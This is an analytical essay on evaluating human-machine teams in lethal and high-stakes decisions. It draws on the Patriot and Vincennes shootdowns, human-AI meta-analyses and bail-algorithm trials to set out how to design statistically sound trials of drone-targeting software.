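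These participants had a steady stream of cases to judge, whereas a crew supervising a weapon may wait days for one. In 2004 an American general asked how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He commanded the home base of the Army's air defense forces, which had shot down two allied aircraft the year before.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

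During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is an American missile system whose radar tracks incoming objects and whose software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mistook it for a missile that homes in on radar transmitters, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's crew probably did not know this, because the equipment seemed to be working. British investigators also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules for opening fire and the operators' training.

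Patriot operators had learned to trust the software. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system ran largely automatically, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot engaged nine in 30 days, while allied aircraft made 41,000 flights through the same skies. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

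Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. That would be an error of commission, like shutting down the wrong engine. The loss of the F/A-18 was more complicated. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the Tornado was lost, commanders put launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. Radar interference then created a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He didn't know, or forgot, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

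Jovchevski and colleagues treat both losses as examples of automation bias, but the term does not describe the second well. The officer did not realize that his order would trigger an attack, so he was not approving one because the software advised it. The formula assumes that people know when they are accepting advice, but here the added safeguard created a new way to accept it by accident.

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, had argued since 1992 that using Patriot in automatic mode was dangerous. He blames the Army's confidence after the 1991 Gulf War, when the system seemed to have performed well and several near misses with friendly aircraft caused no harm. He has a stake in this explanation because his warnings went unheeded, but the Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the training and recommended giving operators more control.

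How bad Patriot's record looks depends on the denominator. The US Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18% of engagements, or two out of 11, but the rate was only two in 41,000 allied flights. The Board estimated that Patriot batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected occasionally. None of these figures compares the team with people alone. The same batteries probably stopped all nine missiles, and Hawley says that intercepting ballistic missiles is too fast and complex for people to control directly. Unaided crews might have spared both aircraft but let some of the missiles through.

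### The Vincennes in 1988

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the USS Vincennes had correct data from the ship's Aegis combat system but did not use it. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later, the captain fired two missiles at the plane, believing it was an F-14 fighter diving at his ship. All 290 people on board died.

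The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. When the first missile left the ship, its Aegis system showed the airliner at about 12,950 feet and climbing. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and at least two remembered the airliner descending. The investigators traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

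The mistake began with a misleading signal. Military aircraft can answer a radio query with a code called Mode II, which civilian airliners don't use. An operator selected the airliner on his console soon after takeoff and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept receiving signals from near the airfield, where it probably picked up a Mode II reply from a military plane on the ground. The operator then reported the airliner as an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the schedule of civilian flights, but the sailor missed Flight 655, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule used a different time zone.

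A petty officer then began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, and eventually he was shouting. His own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists thought stress had led him to unconsciously distort the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer advising the captain passed on the false report without checking his own console, which could have shown him the true altitude. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

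The crew of the Vincennes seem to have believed whichever signals fitted the attack they expected. They accepted one machine signal, the stray Mode II reply, and disregarded others. The pilots near Basra in 2003 made a similar mistake when they decided that the orange panels on a British convoy were rockets. Kahn and colleagues instead describe the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, which would make it the reverse of Patriot, and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The official investigation doesn't support this. Aegis recorded the aircraft's height, speed and transponder code, but it wasn't designed to identify the aircraft's type, and military aircraft could use the civilian code too.

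How much the false altitude reports mattered is uncertain. The admiral who led the investigation thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. The general in charge of US Central Command thought the last false report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that any single fact would have changed the decision, because the aircraft was approaching, was not answering warnings and could have attacked from its true height. Crowe did fault the design of the large screens that the captain watched. They could not show an aircraft's altitude as it changed, so however accurate the radar was, he depended on what others told him.

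### What 106 experiments found

Experiments, unlike accidents, can show how often teams fail, at least for the tasks tested. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for every experiment published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, and those 74 reported 106 experiments and 370 effects.

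They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, which puts experiments with different scoring systems on one scale. The teams did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, that places the average team above about 74% of unassisted people. The teams did somewhat worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

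So there was augmentation on average but no synergy, as in the worked example. The averages conceal a sharp split:

| Which was better alone | Team compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In one experiment, teams of people and an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. For every 100 reviews, people overrode four more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, though their analysis did not test this directly. This doesn't always hold. In experiments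 by Vicente and Matute, an inaccurate AI worsened the performance of people who could have managed without it.

The split matters for two military decisions, whether to give soldiers an AI aid and whether to remove the soldiers once it works. When the AI alone was better than people alone, teams did worse than the AI but much better than unassisted people (g = 0.74). An army might therefore gain a lot from giving soldiers such an aid, then face evidence that the AI would do even better without them.

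Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average, but the kind of task did. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, g for synergy was −0.27. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, but the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) included zero. Deciding whether to fire is a choice between fixed options, the kind of task that supplied about 85% of the effects.

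The results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular system. The researchers also found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helps people, and they did not correct for this, so the figure of 0.64 is probably too high. They found no such signs for synergy. The participants ranged from doctors to students and people paid to do small online jobs. The experiments also predate the much more capable AI of the past three years, and a stronger AI would increase the number of tasks on which people tend to reduce its performance.

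The meta-analysis's most serious limitation for judging weapons is that many of its experiments used a single measure of overall accuracy. The team in the worked example would have scored well for augmentation even though its errors nearly doubled in the unfamiliar cases. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that people may be worth keeping even if they lower average accuracy, as long as they prevent rare but very harmful errors. The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether people prevent or cause the mistakes that would kill civilians.

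### Dividing the cases

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments instead divided the work in advance, so that the person and the AI each handled the parts they did better. The average effect on synergy in those three was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative.

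Agarwal and colleagues have since tested a division by confidence. Their AI, the language model GPT-4o, had no access to the internet, while the participants could search it. First the researchers measured how accurate people were at each level of the AI's stated confidence. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better simply to follow it. In between, they outperformed it. At even odds, where the AI was right half the time, people were right 62% of the time. The researchers then tried several arrangements on new participants:

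| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone (calculated) | about 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

In the usual arrangement, people saw the AI's estimate and made every decision. They again did better than people alone and slightly worse than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than either the usual arrangement or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases added almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from assigning each case to the right decision-maker. In the usual arrangement, people did worse than the AI mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

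This approach needs a machine whose confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers paired people's answers about distorted photographs with those of image-recognition programs, and used a statistical rule to choose whichever answer was more likely to be right. They found that a less accurate program could produce a better team if its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. These teams were simulated, and real people would apply the rule less consistently. Even so, an army that bought the most accurate software could end up with a weaker team.

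In the worked example, suppose the machine detects every unfamiliar case and passes it to a person, who decides without its advice. The machine decides the other 99%. The error rate in the unfamiliar cases falls from 42.5% to 25%, and the overall rate is 5.2%, compared with 5.45% for the machine alone. If the machine instead assigns high confidence to the unfamiliar cases, it decides those too and gets half of them wrong, and the overall rate is 5.45% again.

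Agarwal and colleagues could check their AI's confidence against thousands of statements like those in the test. An enemy can make such a check out of date by changing vehicles or using decoys. Dividing the cases by confidence would also make the system an autonomous weapon whenever the machine was confident enough to attack, and nobody would review the targets it was confidently wrong about.

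## How a fair comparison should be designed

A team's error rate depends on how people respond to the machine's advice, so researchers have to give people the machine and count their mistakes. Suppose an army wants to test software this way, and the software searches drone video and draws a red box around anyone who seems to have a weapon.

The researchers hire actors and film hundreds of short scenes from a drone. The actors play fighters with rifles, farmers with tools, and herders who carry rifles to protect their animals. Drone crews watch each scene and decide whether to attack. The scenes include herders because having a weapon does not make someone a lawful target. A test of only whether crews could tell armed people from unarmed ones would count an attack on a herder as correct.

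### Three arms

An arm of a trial is a set of decisions that people or machines make under the same conditions. This trial needs three.

| Arm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Human alone | The crew watches the video without red boxes and decides |
| Human-machine team | The crew watches the video with red boxes and decides |
| Machine alone | The software's output counts as the decision |

Comparing the team with the human crew alone shows whether the army should issue the software, and comparing the team with the software alone shows whether the crew prevents more mistakes than it adds.

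Researchers can fill the machine-alone arm without building a weapon that fires by itself. The software can process every scene in the background, including those in which the crew sees no boxes, while the researchers record its output. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls this silent deployment. The researchers should decide beforehand how confident the software must be for its output to count as an attack, because they could make the software look better by choosing the threshold afterwards.

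Silent deployment is a fair test only if the machine alone would have received the same video. In real operations, crews steer the camera and zoom in on whatever worries them, so software that analyzes their video benefits from their judgment. Video from a fixed flight path avoids this problem but prevents crews from taking a closer look, which may be one of the most useful things they do. A more realistic trial would use a simulator in which the crew steers the camera in two arms and the software steers it in the third.

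The army could add a fourth arm in which the software decides high-confidence cases and passes the rest to the crew. This division worked best when Agarwal and colleagues tested fact-checking.

### Which people, and under what conditions

How good the software looks depends on whom the researchers compare it with, since a rested instructor in a quiet room will probably make fewer mistakes than a new analyst at the end of a night shift. The army needs to know how the software compares with the crews who would otherwise do the work, in the conditions they would face. Testing only its best crews might lead it to reject software that would help ordinary ones, while testing only exhausted beginners might lead it to buy software that makes competent crews perform worse.

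Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, list six combat conditions that impair soldiers' thinking: noise, heat, time pressure, lack of sleep, stress and pressure to perform. They count a machine's immunity to these as an advantage. But a human-machine team still includes a person, who may check the software's advice less carefully when tired. Researchers should therefore test crews with and without the software, both when rested and when short of sleep. The software's benefit could be larger for tired crews, or it could disappear.

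Some human weaknesses apply only to certain jobs. Trabucco and Heller cite an experiment by Witt and Brockmole in which people holding a gun were more likely to mistake objects in other people's hands for guns. This is a reason to worry about infantry soldiers, but not about drone analysts, who don't hold a gun while they work.

Software also performs worse in some conditions, such as dust, poor light, camouflage or a weak video link. A comparison is misleading if it tests exhausted soldiers against software that receives perfect video, or alert soldiers against software that receives blurred video. All three arms of the study should face the same mixture of easy and difficult scenes.

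Both arms with human crews also need the same intelligence briefing, rules for opening fire and time to decide. Equal training is easy to overlook. If crews with the software take a two-day course that includes practice at spotting weapons, the other crews should get two days of practice too. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of the course for the effect of the software.

### Assigning the software

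If commanders could choose when to switch the software on, they might save it for the hardest scenes, which would make it seem to cause mistakes. Random assignment prevents this. Researchers can randomize by scene, so that each crew sees the boxes in about half of its scenes, or by crew, so that some crews always see them and others never do.

Randomizing by scene needs fewer crews, because each crew is compared with itself. But it assumes that seeing the boxes in one scene does not change how a crew handles the next. Raji and Liu (2025) question this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, which examines an experiment in a Dane County, Wisconsin, court where a judge saw an algorithm's risk score only in even-numbered cases. Judges like to treat cases consistently, so a judge who sees the score in only half of them might largely ignore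 it.

Suppose that when the software disagrees with a drone crew, the crew follows it 50% of the time if they see its advice in half of their scenes, and 70% of the time if they see it in all of them. If it disagrees with them in 10% of scenes, a trial that randomizes by scene will find that the advice changes 5% of decisions. Once the army uses the software all the time, the advice will change 7%. The trial will therefore underestimate the software's benefit if the advice is usually right in these disagreements, or its harm if the advice is usually wrong.

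The bias can also go the other way. Raji and Liu consider people who respond less as warnings accumulate, because they have limited capacity to act on them. If crews behave this way, a crew that gets warnings in only half its scenes will take each one more seriously than it would in daily use. When Raji and Liu applied their models to the Dane County data, changing how they assigned cases to simulated judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for one group of defendants but hardly at all for another. These simulations assume that judges react as the models describe, so they show only how large the bias could have been.

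Randomizing by crew avoids this problem, but one group may get better crews by chance, so the trial needs more crews. Crews on the same base also talk to each other. If those with the software warn the others that it mistakes shovels for rifles, they may look at shovels more carefully too. In that case, the researchers should randomize whole bases or squadrons instead.

A crossover trial is a compromise in which each crew works one period with the software and one without, in random order. This cancels out differences in skill between crews. But crews may remember scenes, so each period needs different scenes of similar difficulty. A crew that has relied on the software's red boxes for a month may also search the video less thoroughly without them, which would make unaided crews look worse than if they had never used the software. A break between the periods helps only if crews return to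 their old habits during it.

Of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 69% randomized by person or team and 19% by decision. About a third of those that randomized by person used a crossover. Another 21 trials had no random assignment and measured people before and after they received advice. In the drone trial, that design would make any improvement from practice look like an effect of the software.

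### Scoring the decisions

Ground truth is the correct answer the researchers use to score each decision. In a staged scene, it comes from the script, which lists who is a fighter and who is a herder. The researchers should have lawyers check the scripts and settle disputed scenes before any crew watches them. Otherwise, the researchers might decide a scene was ambiguous only after seeing that the software got it wrong.

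Old video from real operations is more realistic, but its ground truth is less certain. If a panel of analysts labels people by watching the same video, the panel may repeat the crew's mistakes. In Iraq and Syria, reporters who visited strike sites found misidentification far more often than military assessors, who often relied on video. The problem is worse if the same analysts labeled the software's training data, because the software may have learned their mistakes and the test would count those mistakes as correct. Researchers should therefore use evidence that neither the crew nor the software had, such as interviews at the site. They should also leave out any video used to train the software.

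Crews will know whether they have the software, but the people who score their decisions should not know, because a scorer who believes in the software might judge its users' mistakes more kindly. Blinding scorers matters little when a computer checks a crew's decision to attack against the script, but more when someone must judge how many people an attack would have killed or whether a crew that held fire had time to prevent an ambush. The actors should not know which crews have the software either, in case they behave differently.

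Researchers should count false engagements and missed threats separately, then combine them using severity weights the government has chosen. Before the trial starts, they should register the weights, main outcome and analysis method with an independent body, which can keep them secret if necessary. Otherwise, a developer could test twenty performance measures and publish only the three that favored its product.

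Researchers must also decide what the trial has to prove. A superiority trial tests whether the team makes fewer mistakes than the human alone. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the team is worse by no more than a small margin, which the researchers set in advance. Non-inferiority may be enough if the software has another benefit, such as freeing crews for other work. Heller's rule that autonomous weapons must comply with the law at least as well as soldiers resembles a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero.

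Suppose crews alone attack 2% of the civilians they observe, and the army sets a margin of half a percentage point. Three trials might produce these results:

| Difference in false engagements, team minus human alone (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.9 to −0.3 points | The team is better |
| −0.2 to +0.4 points | The team is not worse by more than the margin, but may not be better |
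| −0.6 to +0.8 points | The trial is inconclusive |

The last result is compatible with an extra eight attacks for every 1,000 civilians that crews observe, so it doesn't show that the software is safe, though an army might describe it as "no significant difference" and conclude that it does. Small trials often produce intervals this wide, so an army that treated "no significant difference" as a pass would make it easier to approve software by testing it badly.

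The margin is a moral choice as well as a statistical one. A margin of half a percentage point would allow 50 additional false engagements for every 10,000 civilians that crews observe. Margins can also accumulate if each new version only has to be non-inferior to the previous one. Four upgrades could then add two percentage points and double the original rate. The army can prevent this by comparing every version with the same human baseline, or with a better one if crews improve.

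A trial that tests for non-inferiority on false engagements should also set a limit for missed threats, because software could otherwise pass by almost never recommending an attack.

### Breaking a legal judgment into tasks

The script for the drone trial labels each person as a lawful target or not, but a crew has to make several judgments to reach that answer. Trabucco and Heller propose studying these judgments one by one. For each rule of international humanitarian law, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires and measure how well current machines and soldiers perform them. They would then estimate how much machines might improve and whether soldiers could too, and identify the situations in which each would comply better.

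They illustrate this with the rule of distinction. In their simpler example, a civilian truck loaded with building supplies is parked in an area where enemy forces operate. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or machine must recognize that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies rather than ammunition. Their other example is based on the 2011 attack in Kunar, in which American soldiers mistook girls cutting grass for fighters. Here the attacker must recognize that the clothes are not uniforms, that nobody is wearing an armed group's insignia, that the girls are cutting grass rather than digging fighting positions, and that they are holding sickles rather than rifles.

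A list like this shows which mistakes a product could prevent. The software in the drone trial might correctly leave the sickles unmarked, but it would not tell the crew whether someone was cutting grass or digging. Small errors also add up across the list. If an attacker gets each of four tasks right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, almost 8% of cases will contain at least one error.

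The errors are unlikely to be independent. Soldiers who expect an attack may misread both the digging and the sickles, as they did in Kunar. Multiplying separate error rates would then give the wrong overall error rate. Researchers could ask crews about each task to learn why mistakes happened, but would still need to score the final decision. They should ask after the crew has decided, because asking whether an object is a sickle might prompt the crew to look again.

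As a plan for a trial, the proposal leaves out human-machine teams, comparing only soldiers with autonomous weapons. It also concentrates on compliance with the law, which is a poor measure of missed threats. Trabucco and Heller suggest that where machines struggle with distinction, armies could let them attack only unquestionably lawful categories of target. This might nearly eliminate unlawful attacks, but complying with distinction doesn't guarantee protection, since a machine that never fired would comply perfectly while protecting nobody.

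They think autonomous weapons will eventually outperform soldiers in some situations, but acknowledge that nobody can say which would do better in their two examples until someone does the research. Even then, their estimates of future ability would remain forecasts, because a trial can only test the machines and soldiers that exist when it takes place.

### When nobody learns the right answer

In a staged scene, the script shows who is a fighter, but real operations have no script to check against. If a crew decides not to attack someone, it may never learn whether that person was a fighter. If it does attack, the explosion may destroy the evidence. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

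Judges face the same problem when they decide on bail. In Dane County, a judge can release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. The mistake is visible if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but when the judge requires bail, nobody can observe what that person would have done without it.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a way to compare all three arms despite this problem. Their method uses a trial that varies only whether the judge sees the algorithm's advice. They count cash bail as a mistake if the person would have committed no new crime after release without payment, and release without payment as a mistake if the person then commits a new crime.

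Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 cases into two equal groups. Judges who don't see the advice release 750 people without payment, of whom 150 commit new crimes and 600 don't. Judges who see it also release 750, of whom 130 commit new crimes and 620 don't. Because the assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. The judges with the advice released 20 more of these people, so they required bail from about 20 fewer. They also released 20 fewer people who committed crimes. The advice therefore prevented about 40 mistakes, although nobody knows the total number of mistakes in each group.

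The method gives a less exact answer for the machine alone. When the judge released someone, the researchers know whether the algorithm's recommendation was right, even if the judge never saw it. When the judge and the algorithm both chose bail, they were either both right or both wrong, so these cases don't affect the comparison. The uncertainty comes from cases where the judge required bail but the algorithm would have released the person. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues reported 89 such cases among the 943 that the judge decided without advice. The algorithm's result is worst if all 89 people would have committed crimes after release, and best if none would have. Data from cases with advice can narrow this range.

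Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from Dane County. The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, scores people on their age, current charge and criminal history. Seeing its recommendation reduced how often the judge disagreed with it, from about 30% of cases to about 25%, but did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes. The algorithm alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, a 2024 language model far weaker than current ones.

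The judge did better than the algorithm if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who committed a crime. At lower weights the data were inconclusive, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

These interim results came from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the advice had moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. For example, among people with the second-highest risk score for new crimes, judges released 45% without payment when they had the advice and 58% when they didn't. Yet 28% of people in cases with the advice committed new crimes, and 27% in cases without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

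Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk people from low-risk people very well, and bail itself prevented few crimes. They estimate that bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. This matters because the method evaluates a decision only by what would have happened after release, a limitation that Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Cash bail for someone who would commit a crime either way therefore counts as correct, even though it does not prevent the crime.

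The method also assumes that the advice can affect the arrested person only through the judge's decision. Danser and colleagues report that prosecutors and defense lawyers also saw the advice. If a lawyer told a client about a high score and the client became more careful, the comparison would be slightly wrong.

An army could use the same approach without letting a machine attack anyone, since the trial varies only what the crew sees. But the method requires a known outcome whenever the decision-maker does not act. Courts keep records of new arrests, whereas an army may not know what happened to someone its crew left alone. Even a person who does nothing suspicious for a month might be a fighter. In real operations, both attacks and decisions to hold fire can therefore have unknown outcomes, so the calculation used for bail no longer works.

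Staged scenes therefore have to provide the main estimate of error rates. Silent deployment in real operations could still show how often crews and software disagree, and investigators could concentrate on those disagreements. Looking only at disagreements would miss cases where both made the same mistake, so investigators should also check a random sample of cases where crew and software agreed, including decisions not to attack.

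### What a one-day test misses

Crews may need weeks to learn when the software fails. They may also grow to trust it too much, or become so annoyed by false alarms that they ignore it. Yet in the median trial that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, each person made only 28 decisions. If software gives bad advice in 1% of cases, about three-quarters of people in a trial of that length will never see it fail. Only 18.6% of the trials examined whether the effect of the advice changed with repeated use or persisted after people stopped receiving it.

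Wang and Baiocchi distinguish four effects, which a longer version of the drone trial could measure. Suppose it lasts 12 weeks and produces these results in the final week:

| Crews | Correct decisions in week 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had the software | 90% |
| Received it in week 12 | 94% |
| Had it for all 12 weeks | 92% |
| Had it for 11 weeks, then lost it | 87% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain when crews first receive the software, here four percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the change from repeated use, here a loss of two points. Together they make up the *global effect*, a gain of two points, which is what the army would get from using the software all the time. The *skilling effect* compares crews who have lost the software with crews who never had it. Here the crews who lost it do three points worse, which suggests that their own skills have faded.

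A one-day test would measure only the immediate effect and overstate the lasting benefit by a factor of two. It would also miss the danger to a force that loses its software when an enemy jams its data link. Alternatively, new users might do worse at first and improve with practice, in which case the army should train them in a simulator before they use the software in combat.

These figures would not explain why the benefit shrank. Crews might have begun to accept bad advice or reject good advice, so the army would need to compare how often they did each.

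Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects over time. Some people always have the software, some never do, some receive it at a random time and some lose it at a random time. But fewer people contribute to each comparison. In one set of simulations, where people gradually came to trust the software too much, this design estimated the global effect more accurately than randomizing by decision only when the trial had at least 175 people. When the growth in trust was weaker, the design needed more than 3,600 people to be more accurate. Randomizing by decision, however, cannot separate the other three effects without further assumptions. An army with few crews could use a simpler version of the stepped design in which every change happens in the last week, as in the table.

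The trial also has to include software failures that crews do not expect. Crews who see a mistake every few minutes will stay more alert than they would after weeks of good advice, so mistakes should be about as rare as in real use and come at random times, some of them late in the trial. The researchers should not announce that they are testing reactions to bad advice, because crews will then look for it. Some mistakes should be false alarms, such as a red box around a farmer with a shovel, and others should be omissions, such as a fighter without a box.

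Researchers should use scenes in which the software fails on its own, such as those where fighters have changed their clothes or covered their rifles, because mistakes inserted by hand may be easier to notice. Crews without the software should watch the same scenes, since some would fool people even without the software's advice. The difference between the two groups shows how much harm the bad advice does.

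### A specification for the trial

The following design would suit an army deciding whether to issue the software, and whether to keep the crew once it has.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to attack people in drone video; scenes include fighters, unarmed civilians and armed civilians |
| Arms | Human alone, human-machine team, and machine alone through silent deployment |
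| Crews | A random sample of those who would do the work, with equal training time |
| Assignment | Random, by crew, or by squadron if crews talk to each other |
| Conditions | The same scenes, briefing, rules and time limit; rested and sleep-deprived shifts in both human arms |
| Ground truth | Scripts that lawyers approve before any crew sees the scenes |
| Scoring | By people who do not know which arm made the decision |
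| Main outcome | Expected harm per decision, with severity weights registered in advance |
| Other outcomes | False engagements per civilian observed, missed threats per fighter observed, and acceptance of good and bad advice |
| Test for issuing the software | The team causes less expected harm than the human alone, and neither type of error rises by more than a set margin |
| Test for removing the crew | The machine alone is non-inferior to the team on both types of error, including in unfamiliar scenes |
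| Length | Twelve weeks, with some crews gaining or losing the software in the last week |
| Machine failures | Rare, unannounced and randomly timed, with the same scenes shown to crews without the software |

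## How many decisions it takes to measure rare mistakes

Even a well-designed trial can be too small to detect grave mistakes. Suppose drone crews working alone attack one in every 1,000 civilians they observe. If a trial shows them 500 civilians, there is a 61% chance that they will attack none. If software doubled their error rate, there would still be a 37% chance that they would attack none.

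### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a crew has the same probability p of making a mistake in each decision, and the decisions are independent. The probability of no mistakes in n decisions is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect record rules out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

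upper limit for p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, researchers need about 3,000 decisions without a mistake to show that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one mistake occurs, they need about 4,700.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death. Yet the upper limits for the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

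Good systems often fail such a test. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 decisions. It would need an error rate of about 1 in 13,400 to have an 80% chance of making none.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the limit of 3/n can mislead people who use it to compare options, because it is a pessimistic bound rather than an estimate. Suppose crews have made 20 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, or 1 in 5,000, and new software has made none in 3,000. Comparing the crews' rate with the software's upper limit of 1 in 1,000 would make the software look five times worse, when the data can't yet show which is better.

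### Comparing two arms

To find out whether software reduces mistakes, researchers have to estimate two error rates and the difference between them. They usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (the power). Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of decisions in each arm:

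n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The number 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.842 to 80% power. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the two terms in the square brackets are 0.239 and 0.103. The square of their sum is 0.117, and dividing by 0.005² gives about 4,700.

| Error rate without software | Error rate with software | Decisions per arm | Expected mistakes in both arms |
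|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 70 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 | 630 |

The first two rows require the same number of mistakes, about 70, but when mistakes are ten times rarer, crews have to make ten times as many decisions to reach that number. The third row shows how many more decisions it takes to detect a smaller improvement.

The second comparison would take 94,000 decisions in total, more than three times the 26,227 American air strikes in one count for Afghanistan from 2014 to 2021. A trial with staged scenes could reach that number, but only scenes with civilians in them would count towards the rate of false engagements. Non-inferiority trials are large too. If crews attack 2% of the civilians they observe, the software does not change that rate, and the army sets a margin of half a percentage point, each arm needs about 12,300 decisions about civilians.

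### Many decisions by few people

These figures assume that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same crew are not. A careless crew may make many of the mistakes in its arm, so assigning one such crew to a different arm could reverse the result.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, for which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives this formula:

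design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of decisions per crew, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between crews. In practice ρ is mostly between 0 and 0.20. Even a value of 0.01 matters a great deal when each crew makes many decisions. The following numbers would be needed to detect a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% if researchers randomized by crew:

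| Decisions per crew | Decisions per arm | Crews per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,100 | 512 |
| 100 | 9,400 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 52,000 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 475,000 | 48 |

No number of decisions would be enough with fewer than about 47 crews in each arm. A crossover trial needs fewer crews, but the software may still help some crews more than others.

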